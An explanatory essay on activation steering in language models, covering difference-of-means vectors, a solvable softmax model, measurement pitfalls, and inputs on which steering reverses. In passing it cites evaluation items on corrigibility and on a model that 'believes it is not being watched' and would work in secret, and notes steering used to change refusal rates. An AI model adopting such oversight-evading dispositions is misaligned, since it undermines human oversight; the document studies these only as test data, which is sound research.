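# Why steering a language model along a concept direction gives inconsistent results

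## What steering is and how its effect is measured

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a fixed vector to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while predicting the next word. The experimenter takes this vector to represent a concept, such as truthfulness or refusal. Adding it should make the concept more present in the output, and subtracting it should do the opposite. Researchers have used steering to change how readily models refuse requests, and to reduce invented facts and flattery. They also use it to study how models work. If steering along a direction changes the output, that looks like evidence that the direction plays a part in the model's own computation.

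Steering gives inconsistent results. On some inputs, it shifts the model's behaviour the opposite way from what was intended. Subtracting a direction often doesn't have the opposite effect of adding it. Untargeted behaviours change as well, and some directions that detect a concept very well suppress it when added. Explaining why anyone would expect more consistent results requires a rough picture of how the model works.

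### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, usually several thousand numbers long in current open models, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often 30 to 50. Within each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then processes each token position separately.

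Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines it as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that attention and the feed-forward networks have added so far. A vector that an experimenter adds at a middle layer therefore stays in the sum, and every later layer computes with it.

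After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, its logit. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, by raising e to each logit and dividing by the total:

p(z) = exp(ℓ_z) / Σ exp(ℓ_z′)

Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

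### The steering rule and its vectors

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the rule as

h ← h + αv

where h is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Positive steering means α above zero and negative steering means α below zero. Both terms describe what the experimenter does. For what happens to the output there are two other words, promotion (the concept becomes more present) and suppression (it becomes less present), and much of the trouble with steering is that the two pairs of words do not line up.

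Some researchers vary this rule by steering the output of single attention heads instead of the residual stream, or by rescaling the vector first. This makes values of α hard to compare across experiments. Sadeghi and Becker multiply the push by the length of h but still use a strength ten times smaller for Google's Gemma-3-12B than for the Llama and Qwen models in the same study.

The most common choice of v is the difference-of-means vector. The experimenter collects texts that show the concept and texts that do not, runs the model on both sets, and averages each set's activations at one layer. The vector is the first average minus the second, v = μ₊ − μ₋. The texts often come in pairs, for example the same question followed by an answer that shows the behaviour in one text and an answer that does not in the other.

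*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a theorem that supports using the difference of means. The theorem concerns adding a single vector v to the activation h₋ of each text without the concept. The expected squared distance from the result to the activation h₊ of the text's partner with the concept, E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖², is smallest when v = E[h₊ − h₋], which is the difference of means. The theorem does not account for what later layers do with the shifted activation, and Im and Li note that the best vector on average need not be the best for each sample.

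Another kind of direction comes from a probe, a linear classifier trained to tell texts with the concept from texts without it. Its weights form a vector with the same dimension as h, so one can add them to h as well. This vector can point in quite a different direction from the difference of means. Suppose h has two coordinates, the concept adds 1 to the first, and some unrelated feature of the text adds the same random amount to both. The best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the random amount, so its weights are (1, −1). The difference of means is (1, 0) because the concept doesn't affect the second coordinate, but steering along the probe weights would change that coordinate too.

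Sparse autoencoder features are a third source of steering directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time, each with its own direction. Researchers don't have to specify the concepts beforehand; they name each feature after looking at the texts on which it is active. In the best-known example, researchers turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and the model wrote about the bridge. Many such experiments "clamp" the feature, holding its coefficient at a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount. Because there are thousands of features, the method also needs a way to choose among them. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests one variant that uses the feature that best detects the concept.

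### The assumption behind the practice

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which in its best-known form holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), if a single direction encodes a feature, then adding or subtracting that direction gives control over the feature.

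The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form (all features, or nearly all, are directions) and a weak form (some are). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) collects counterexamples to the strong form, including days of the week and months of the year, which language models arrange in a circle. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. Lee, Canby and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can be tested only for a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. This seems right, and it means that success with sentiment in one model doesn't justify assuming that steering for honesty will work in another.

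Steering needs more than the hypothesis. The inner product v·h can serve as a score for how strongly a concept is present in a text. Researchers measure how well the score works by its AUC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding αv to h changes the score to v·h + α‖v‖², so the score always rises when α is positive and falls when α is negative. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, point out that this holds regardless of what happens to the output.

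Steering therefore assumes that the direction separates texts with the concept from texts without it, and that the later layers respond to a raised score as they would to a text that really has the concept. If both assumptions hold, adding the direction promotes the concept. Subtracting it should then suppress the concept, an expectation Im and Li state explicitly.

Theory supports the second part only at the end of the model. Adding αv to the last residual-stream vector, just before the matrix that produces the logits, changes the logits by α times a fixed amount, and subtracting it causes exactly the opposite change (leaving aside a normalisation step that many models apply there). The best-known formal treatment, by Park and colleagues, connects the claims that a concept has a direction, that a linear probe can measure it and that adding a vector can change it. Lee and colleagues object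 that the proof covers only the last layer. Most steering is applied in the middle layers, where it has been most effective in experiments, and many nonlinear steps lie between those layers and the output.

### Four ways to measure an effect

Researchers commonly use four measures to tell whether steering a model worked, and these can disagree about the same run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the most careful comparison of the three numerical ones. Activation patching is a related technique in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. The paper's advice also applies to steering, because in both cases researchers change activations and then look at the output.

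To measure the **logit difference**, the experimenter picks two answers, one that shows the concept and one that does not, and subtracts the second answer's logit from the first's. The softmax denominator cancels, so this equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes. The logit difference changes smoothly and captures partial effects, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree. However, it does not distinguish a rise in one answer's logit from a fall in the other's. A push that damages the model also tends to flatten all its preferences. If the model began with a strong preference for the answer without the concept, the damage alone shrinks that preference, which can be mistaken for promotion of the concept.

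**Next-token probability** is closer to what a user would see, but it distorts the size of the effect. Adding 2 to a token's logit, with the others fixed, multiplies its odds by about 7.4. This raises a token at 0.2% to about 1.5%, and a token at 15% to about 57%. The distortion matters especially when comparing positive and negative α. For a token at 2%, raising the logit by 2 brings it to 13%, a gain of eleven percentage points, while lowering the logit by 2 brings it to 0.3%, a loss of less than two. Some apparent sign asymmetry (negative steering that fails to produce the opposite of positive steering) can thus come from the measure alone. Zhang and Nanda (2023) report in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that measuring probability can also miss parts of a model that work against the right answer.

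**Rank** is a token's position when all possible next tokens are ordered by probability. It can show the effect of steering even on tokens whose probabilities are close to zero. But it changes only when the token changes order with another, so a large change in logits may not affect it, while a tiny one can if two tokens had nearly equal logits.

For open-ended text, researchers usually have another language model rate how strongly the concept is present. Yang and colleagues use a scale of 0, 1 and 2, with separate scores for fluency and relevance to the instruction, because incoherent text may still mention the concept. The judge sees only the text the model produced, so it misses shifts too small to change a word. It can also be wrong. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a judge to score trait and coherence from 0 to 100, then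 checks the ordering with pairwise comparisons. The same judge makes those comparisons, so they would probably not reveal its own bias. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses a more independent check, comparing the judge's scores with classifiers that work on activations, and found similar results.

An example from Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, shows how much the measures can disagree. They steered a model towards myopia, the preference for rewards now over better ones later. The prompt offered a new car today or a better one in a year and ended "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". The steered model continued with "latter", choosing to wait, so a judge would presumably record a failure. Steering also raised the probability of "latter" from 0.31 to 0.39, and its rank from second to joint first. But it raised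 the probability of "immediate" much more, to 0.39 from about 0.004 at most, since "immediate" was not among the ten most likely tokens before steering. The logit difference between "immediate" and "latter" therefore rose from −4.3 or lower to about zero, a large effect in the intended direction. A judge would have missed this effect, as would anyone who tracked only the probability or rank of "latter", but the probability and rank of "immediate" both show it.

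The measured effect of steering also depends on the test's format. Pres and colleagues steered a model towards corrigibility, which here means being willing to let people change its programming. When given two lettered options, the model authorised a change to its tone of speech, but when asked the same question without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. Many steering results are based on the logits or probabilities of answer letters, so a success may not extend to ordinary conversation.

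### Reading, changing and using

The choice of measure depends on which of three separate questions one is asking about a direction: whether the concept can be read from it, whether steering along it changes the output, or whether the model uses it on ordinary inputs without steering.

AUC measures how well a concept can be read from a model's activations, but only as the experimenter has defined that concept. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy on its activations, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. The activations did contain the information, but encoded by whose stone it was rather than by color.

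A direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer the model well. Sadeghi and Becker built a graded series of directions, from a probe-like classifier to the difference of means, and tested each for both detection and steering in three models. They set the steering strengths so that every direction disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. The best detectors had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, the best detector moved the model's answers only 21 to 64% as far as the difference of means did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference of means, so the gap depends on the concept.

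A change in the output does not show that the model uses the direction, because any disturbance of the same size might also change the output. Researchers usually check for this by repeating the experiment with a random vector. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on factual questions, the models declined to answer more of the questions they had previously answered wrongly and inconsistently. The increase was 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions with the same side effect on neutral text produced increases of 7, 9 and 1 points, so most, but not all, of the effect was specific to the chosen direction.

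Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction between forming a representation and using it, but they count a representation as used if any specified intervention on it produces the matching change in output. This definition seems too broad, because a successful steering run would meet it. A steering vector can push activations to values they never reach on normal text, and the output may then change by a route that normal text never takes. Evidence of use has to come from the model's ordinary runs, for example from directional ablation, which removes the part of an activation that already lies along the direction and tests whether the behaviour persists without it.

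## What a solvable model predicts for adding and subtracting a direction

Steering would still be somewhat inconsistent even if a concept had a perfect direction and no later layers came between the steering vector and the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse this case in a model simple enough to solve on paper. Their results help identify which surprises follow from the softmax alone and which need another explanation.

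### Concepts as sets of tokens

The paper first simplifies the data. A concept is a set of tokens, and every token belongs to exactly one concept. In the paper's example, the three concepts are lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters, with three characters each. A context, meaning the text so far, contains tokens from a single concept, such as "aab", though the next token may come from another. A token's probability depends only on whether the context is of its own concept. Token z has probability a_z if it is and a smaller probability b_z if it isn't, so "b" is more likely after "aab" than after "ABB".

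The network is equally simple, with no attention heads or feed-forward layers. It stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W, with one row per token, to get the logits. Training can set every h and every entry of W freely. Researchers call this an unconstrained features model and justify it by arguing that large networks are flexible enough to fit almost any training data. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then assume perfect training, so that the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. They came close to this on a toy dataset, where they trained such a model to a loss of about 1.3318 and the lowest possible loss was about 1.3317.

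The steering vector v is the difference of means, taken over a set P of q contexts with the target concept and a set N of q contexts without it. Its effect on the output depends on one number for each token, which the paper calls the token's log-odds:

M(z) = (1/q) · [ Σ log p(z | c) over c in P − Σ log p(z | c) over c in N ]

This is the average log-probability of z after contexts with the concept, minus the average after contexts without it. A token with M = 2 is about e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely after contexts with the concept as after contexts without it.

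Under the two-probability assumption, every token of the target concept has M(z) = log(a_z/b_z), which is positive. Every other token has M(z) = −(q_z/q) · log(a_z/b_z), where q_z counts the contexts in N from that token's concept. This is negative, or zero if the token's concept does not appear in N. The experimenter's choice of negative texts therefore determines which tokens are opposed to the steering vector. If the target is lower-case letters and N contains only capitals, then capitals have negative log-odds and Greek letters have zero log-odds. If N is half capitals and half Greek, both have negative log-odds, each half as large as it would be if N contained only that concept.

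### Why adding a vector multiplies probabilities

Steering replaces h with h + αv. The logits are W times the activation, so the new logit of z is its old logit plus α times the gap between its average logit over P and its average logit over N. After perfect training, each logit equals log p(z | c) plus a constant that is the same for all tokens in that context. The softmax cancels these constants, which leaves log p(z | c) + αM(z). Taking exponentials and dividing by the total gives

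p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

Adding a vector to the activation multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

Positive and negative steering have exactly opposite effects on the logits, as with any vector added just before the output matrix. Steering changes the logit difference between tokens x and y by α(M(x) − M(y)) in every context.

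A made-up example with four tokens shows how differently the same push affects their probabilities. Suppose a model is about to continue "The news left her feeling", and the target concept is joy. "Happy" and "glad" belong to the concept, "tired" has log-odds of zero, and "sad" is opposed to the vector.

| Next token | M | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
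| glad | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| tired | 0 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| sad | −1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Joy in total | | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.99 |

For α = 1, multiplying 0.10 by e², 0.05 by e, 0.60 by 1 and 0.25 by 1/e gives 0.74, 0.14, 0.60 and 0.09, which sum to 1.57. Dividing each product by that sum gives the probabilities in the table's α = 1 column.

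Positive steering raises the total probability of joy by 41 percentage points, while negative steering of the same strength lowers it by only 13. Joy started at 15%, so its probability could not have fallen by more than 15 points. The asymmetry comes from measuring probability. The logarithm of the ratio between joy's probability and everything else's changes almost equally in both directions, rising by 1.97 at α = 1 and falling by 1.96 at α = −1. For a concept that began at 85%, subtraction would look much stronger than addition.

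The probability that subtraction removes must also go to other tokens. At α = −1, "sad" rises from 0.25 to 0.52. This 27-point gain is about twice what the joy tokens lose, because "tired", which is unrelated to the concept, loses another 14 points. "Sad" happens to be an opposite of joy, but subtraction favours whichever tokens have the lowest M, and these need not be related to the concept's opposite.

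A weak push can raise a token's probability without changing its rank. At α = 0.3 the probability of "happy" has risen by three quarters, but it is still in third place, just below "sad". It moves into second place only when α passes 0.305, and into first at about 0.90. An experimenter who tracked its rank, or who always took the most likely token, would see no effect at 0.3.

### Tokens that rise and then fall

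"Glad" belongs to the target concept, yet steering towards joy eventually makes it less likely. It climbs from 0.05 to 0.09 at α = 1 and drops to 0.02 at α = 3. This follows from the derivative of the steered probability:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − mean of M under p_α)

As α increases, a token gains probability as long as its log-odds M exceed the average M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This average rises with α because its derivative is a variance, which is positive. It is near the lowest M at very negative α and approaches the highest M at very positive α. A token with an M between these extremes becomes more likely until the average passes its M, and then becomes less likely. The probability of "glad" peaks at α ≈ 1.03, when "happy" has become likely enough to raise the average to "glad"'s M of 1. The probability of "tired" peaks at exactly α = 0, so steering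 in either direction makes it less likely.

Only the tokens with the highest M, which gain probability at every step, and those with the lowest M, which lose it at every step, don't follow this pattern. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that tokens outside the target concept peak at a smaller α than tokens inside it. They infer that a middle range of α is useful, where the unrelated tokens are already losing probability and the model still spreads its probability over several words for the concept. In the example, α = 1 is roughly in that range, and by α = 3 nearly every continuation would be "happy".

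The position of the peak depends on the context, so measuring a single token can be misleading. Suppose the prompt is more cheerful and the model begins with "happy" at 0.60, "glad" at 0.20, "tired" at 0.15 and "sad" at 0.05. The average M is already 1.35, above the log-odds of "glad", so "glad" falls to 0.11 at α = 1, even though the combined probability of "happy" and "glad" rises from 0.80 to 0.97. If we measured only "glad", this input would look anti-steerable, meaning that steering has the opposite of the intended effect on it.

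The total for the target concept never reverses in this model. Its log-ratio against all other tokens changes at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. The first average is always positive and the second never is, so the total rises with α in every context, along an S-shaped curve. A concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest log-odds shrinks towards zero in both directions, as "tired" does. (The paper's commentary describes such a concept as returning to its unsteered value, but the limit in the theorem is a probability of zero.)

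Park and colleagues earlier predicted that steering would not change the probabilities of concepts other than the target. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own analysis partly to the earlier model's stronger assumptions, which include orthogonal concept directions. Another reason they give is that sampled text doesn't reveal changes in probabilities that stay very low.

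### What a push costs

Steering also changes how well the model predicts ordinary text. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the tokens that actually come next, and lower is better. Near α = 0, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that steering raises it by

½ · α² · (the variance of M in each context, averaged over contexts)

The formula has no term proportional to α, so small pushes in either direction produce about the same very small increase. In the first joy example, the variance of M is 0.7, and the formula predicts an increase of 0.0035 at α = ±0.1. The exact values are 0.0036 for adding and 0.0034 for subtracting. At α = ±1 the exact values are much further apart, at 0.45 for adding and 0.27 for subtracting.

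As the steering strength α increases, the increase in cross-entropy grows faster than the gain in joy. Going from α = 0.1 to α = 1 multiplies the gain in joy by about 15 and the increase in cross-entropy by about 125. The theorem therefore gives a reason to prefer the smallest strength that produces the desired effect. But because it treats all prediction errors alike, it doesn't identify which behaviours get worse, so researchers have to measure those side effects directly.

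Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This follows almost directly from their model's assumption of perfect training, which makes the unsteered predictions the best possible, so any change can only make them worse. A real model's predictions are not the best possible on every kind of text, so the proof does not rule out that a small amount of steering could improve them on some kinds.

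### Very large strengths in real transformers

As α grows without limit, the solvable model gives all its probability to the tokens with the highest log-odds. A real transformer behaves differently because it normalises its activations, rescaling each vector to a standard length before every attention and feed-forward step and again before the output matrix. If an experimenter adds αv at layer ℓ, the logits at the end are

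W · LN(h + αv + R(α))

where LN is the normalisation, h is the unsteered activation at layer ℓ, and R(α) is the sum of everything that the later layers add in the steered run. Since each of those layers receives a rescaled input, its output has a maximum size however large α becomes. The term αv has no maximum. For a large enough α it swamps both h and R(α), the final normalisation removes its length, and the logits approach W · LN(v). For negative α they approach W · LN(−v).

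Neither limit contains h, so the prompt no longer affects the predictions. The model gives the same next-token probabilities whether the user asked about cooking or tax law. This also explains why cross-entropy levels off at high strengths instead of continuing to rise quadratically. Once the predictions no longer depend on the text, increasing the strength further cannot make them much worse.

In many current models, LN only rescales the vector and its coordinates, so the limiting logits for −v are exactly the negatives of those for +v. The order of all tokens therefore reverses, and the tokens least likely under extreme addition become the most likely under extreme subtraction. If v represents joy, these tokens may include words for misery, but with a vocabulary of many thousands they may equally include fragments of computer code.

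### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters, which they trained themselves, to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two smaller Qwen 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy and mathematics. To build each vector, they had a larger Gemma model write 500 texts displaying the concept and compared these with 500 texts that the model to be steered had produced from an empty prompt. In some runs, they compared them with texts about the opposite concept instead. They added the vector at every position of the prompt.

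For single tokens, they picked the eight most likely at α = 200 and traced their probabilities back to α = 0. Most rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout, as the theorem predicts. This selection favours tokens that become likely under strong steering, so the plots are better evidence for the shapes of the curves than for how common each shape is. In the middle and late layers, the chosen tokens usually fitted the concept. For joy, they included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". For lying, they included "absurd" and "thieves" but also "truth". The lying vector seems to raise the probability of words about lying, which is not the same as making the model lie, so a set of tokens is a limited way to represent a behaviour.

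The cross-entropy prediction had the strongest support. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy followed a U-shaped curve around α = 0 and plateaued at large strengths. A steering vector for evil also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The results for whole concepts were less clean. At each strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 continuations for each of 12 prompts and asked a judge model whether the concept was present. The instructions were lenient: any related word counted, even in a sentence that made no sense. The predicted S-shape appeared more often than not, in the paper's own assessment, with several kinds of exception:

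- Steering in early layers gave erratic curves, and the tokens that took over often had nothing to do with the concept.
- Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and harder concepts such as lying gave messier curves than joy did.
- At some strengths a punctuation mark became the most likely token, so the text degenerated and the concept disappeared from it.
- In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for evil rose, dipped and rose again. The judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter prompt with counterexamples removed most of the early rise.

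The last exception is a measurement fault, and the punctuation problem is compatible with the theory, which allows unrelated tokens to peak before α becomes large. Early layers are a more serious problem for the theory, as is another result. The solvable model predicts that the tokens with the most extreme log-odds will dominate at large α. In the tests, this was generally true when the log-odds came from the final layer, but generally false when they came from intermediate layers. So for middle-layer steering, the model predicts the general shape of the curves but not which tokens will dominate.

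### Subtracting only what promotes the concept

If subtracting a vector promotes the tokens opposed to it, an obvious fix is to leave those tokens' logits unchanged. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this in Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs language model with concept directions built into its architecture. Just before the output matrix, the model rewrites its activation as a sum of concept vectors plus a remainder, so each logit is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and the remainder. A concept with unit direction e contributes to the logit of token v in proportion to a(v) = W_v · e, where W_v is that token's row of the output matrix.

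Plain suppression subtracts s · a(v) from every logit, with s as the strength. This multiplies each token's probability by exp(−s · a(v)) before rescaling, which is the formula from the solvable model with a(v) in place of M. Tokens with negative a(v) therefore gain. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" went up. Their repair is a gate that keeps only the positive contributions:

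new logit of v = old logit − s · max(0, a(v))

In the joy example, gated subtraction at strength 1 would lower the total probability for joy from 0.15 to 0.04, nearly as far as plain subtraction does. "Sad" would rise only from 0.25 to 0.28, and "tired" from 0.60 to 0.68. The removed probability spreads over the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities without steering, so their probabilities relative to each other don't change.

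Which tokens count as opposed to the concept depends partly on how training happened to set the output matrix. This weakness of the gate does not appear in the four-token example. Adding the same vector to every row of the matrix would raise all logits equally and leave the model's probabilities unchanged. But it would also shift every a(v) by the same amount, and some contributions would change sign.

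Madsen and colleagues also combine the gate with ordinary negative steering in earlier layers. This steering has no gate, so it could bring back some of the unwanted promotion. Their main evidence for the gate is the publishing example, and the steering scores in the main text are for promotion, so it is unclear how well the full method suppresses a concept in generated text.

### What later layers can do to the push

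The solvable model sends the steering vector straight to the output matrix. In a transformer, the vector first passes through the later layers, whose response is the term R(α). For small α, and ignoring normalisation, the effect on the logits depends on v plus the change in R per unit of α. If that change points against v, it weakens the effect of steering, or reverses it if the change outweighs v.

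In a toy example of such a reversal, the later layers respond with −3 · tanh(α) times v, which levels off as R(α) must. The net push is then α − 3 · tanh(α). At α = 1 this is about −1.3, so adding the vector suppresses the concept, and subtracting it promotes the concept by the same amount. The net push crosses zero just below α = 3 and reaches about +1 at α = 4. A reversal that comes from later layers should therefore disappear at extreme strengths if v itself favours the concept's tokens at the output, although by then the output may no longer depend on the prompt.

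R(α) also depends on the prompt, so the later layers may preserve the effect of steering on one input and counteract it on another. The solvable model cannot reproduce this variation, because steering shifts its logits by the same amount in every context. It also cannot produce an inverted-steering vector, which detects a concept well but suppresses it when added. Something the solvable model omits must explain both, and the response of later layers is an obvious candidate.

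How strongly later layers respond seems to vary a great deal. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests this directly by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting the same vector at a later one. If the layers in between had already turned the added vector into some other lasting change, the effect would have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, seven in a Qwen model and seven in a Llama model, the task-specific effect vanished unless the subtraction came late, at blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. For most of the network, then, the effect depended on the added vector still being present in the residual stream. This supports the solvable model's focus on the term αv, at least for the simple word tasks tested.

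*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a similarly orderly result for steering at layer 16. The distance between the steered model's sparse autoencoder features and those on a reference dataset followed a roughly parabolic curve in α, both at layer 16 and at four later layers up to layer 31. The best value of α also stayed in a similar range across these layers.

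In other cases the later layers undo most of the push. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens over many steps, and steers a signal that tracks how far this process has advanced. When the signal was steered at layer 6, probes in the final blocks gave almost the same readings as they did without steering. Only extreme steering targets left a lasting difference. This may partly explain why early-layer steering worked so poorly in the tests of the solvable model, though ordinary language models may not correct themselves in the same way.

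One can also measure how sensitive the later layers are before choosing where to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes adding ten small random vectors at a layer, each 1% of the activation's length, and dividing the average change in the logits by the vectors' length. A high value is meant to indicate that steering there will be unpredictable. Because the vectors are random, this measures how much later layers amplify disturbances in general. It cannot show whether they will oppose a particular concept direction, and the paper relies mainly on a different predictor.

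A model may not respond to a direction added at an earlier layer, even if the direction comes from its own output stage. After the main phase of Steerling-8B's training, Madsen and colleagues injected such concept directions into its earlier layers. For roughly a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, the model's internal detector for the concept stayed near zero at every strength they tried. They attribute this to the lack of such injections during training. When they added short training phases with injected directions, the model began to detect the target concept after a single injection, and its steering scores improved.

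## Contrastive vectors that work on average and reverse on some inputs

If the later layers respond differently to different prompts, a vector that promotes a concept on most inputs can suppress it on others. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure how often this happens, and they introduced the term "anti-steerable" for inputs on which a vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Their vectors still promote the intended concept on average, whereas the inverted-steering vectors of Torop and colleagues generally suppress it.

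### Steerability as a slope

Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them from a collection that a language model had written to test other models' traits and opinions. One question, for the behaviour "believes it is not being watched by humans", quotes a statement about reaching goals better by working in secret and asks whether the model would say it. The options are "(A) No" and "(B) Yes", and B is the positive answer.

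To build a difference-of-means vector, Tan and colleagues appended each of the two answers in turn to each training question, recorded the residual stream at the answer's token, and averaged the positive-minus-negative differences over the questions. Researchers call this version contrastive activation addition. They steered a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters at layer 13 of 32, and a Qwen 1.5 chat model with 14 billion parameters at layer 21.

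On each test question they measured m(α), the logit difference between the positive and the negative answer, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to the seven values and called its slope the steerability. Since the strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope is

s = Σ α · m(α) / Σ α² = Σ α · m(α) / 7

A slope of 1 means that each unit of α multiplies the odds of the positive answer over the negative one by e, about 2.7. An input with a negative slope is called anti-steerable. In the solvable model, the probability of "glad" could fall while the probability of joy as a whole rose, but a logit difference between two fixed answers can't reverse in that way.

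The slope doesn't show whether adding the vector has a larger or smaller effect than subtracting it. Suppose adding the vector raises m by 1 per unit of α on some input, and subtracting it leaves m unchanged. The slope is then 3.5/7 = 0.5, the same as for an input where m changes by 0.5 per unit of α in both directions.

### How many inputs reverse

Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and some were negative. On several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. The slopes for questions about corrigibility mostly formed a single cluster well above zero. The slopes for questions about myopia formed two clusters, and on some datasets with two clusters, one lay below zero.

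If the share of inputs with negative slopes is near 50%, it needs careful interpretation, because even tiny negative slopes count. A random vector with no systematic effect would presumably also lower the logit difference on about half of the inputs. A separate cluster of negative slopes is better evidence of real reversal than the share alone.

Choosing the wrong layer doesn't seem to explain the failures. When Tan and colleagues searched all layers again on the worst datasets, the best layer was almost always the one they had already used. Datasets that were hard to steer in Llama also tended to be hard to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But both models answered the same machine-written questions, so badly written questions could also produce this correlation.

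They also tested vectors under changed prompts, for example by telling the model that humans were watching it. Vectors that steered well under the original prompt usually still did under the changed one (the rank correlation across datasets was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the effect was weaker on average. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

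### The answer-letter bias

Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the positive answer, so that the vector wouldn't simply represent "B" as opposed to "A". In the solvable model, a vector shifts the logit of "A" relative to "B" by the same amount in every context, so with the letters balanced it would help on half the questions exactly as much as it hurt on the other half. Any average success in a real model therefore depends on later layers combining the vector with the content of the options.

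The letter assigned to the positive answer still affected steering, which worked better with B on one corrigibility dataset and with A on a self-awareness dataset. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes". These two factors explained a large part of the variation between inputs on some datasets, but left most of it unexplained on others.

Such a bias can produce the two clusters. Suppose steering towards the behaviour contributes 0.5 to the slope on every question, and a side effect favouring the letter A adds 1 when A is the positive answer and subtracts 1 when B is. The slope is then 1.5 on the A questions and −0.5 on the B questions. If each type makes up half of the dataset, the average slope is 0.5 even though half of the inputs are anti-steerable.

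This differs from language models' tendency to prefer one answer position, which adds a constant to m(α) without changing its slope, so correcting for that tendency wouldn't help. Tan and colleagues suspect that the vector itself also encodes the answer letter. If the letter's contribution were the same on every question, balancing would have cancelled it. So either the contribution varies between questions, or the later layers respond differently depending on which letter is positive. Their experiments don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

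### Seven prompts and two predictors

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether better training prompts would produce a cleaner vector, using 36 datasets of the same kind and again Llama 2 7B. They varied whether the prompt included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Seven of the eight combinations are usable, because without any of the three the positive and negative prompts would be identical.

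All seven kinds of vector raised the logit difference when averaged over the datasets, and none was clearly best. But adding the vector at α = 1 lowered the logit difference for about a third of inputs, which were counted as anti-steerable. This share ranged from 3% to 50% on individual datasets. Because the definition doesn't include negative steering, these shares are not strictly comparable with those based on a slope.

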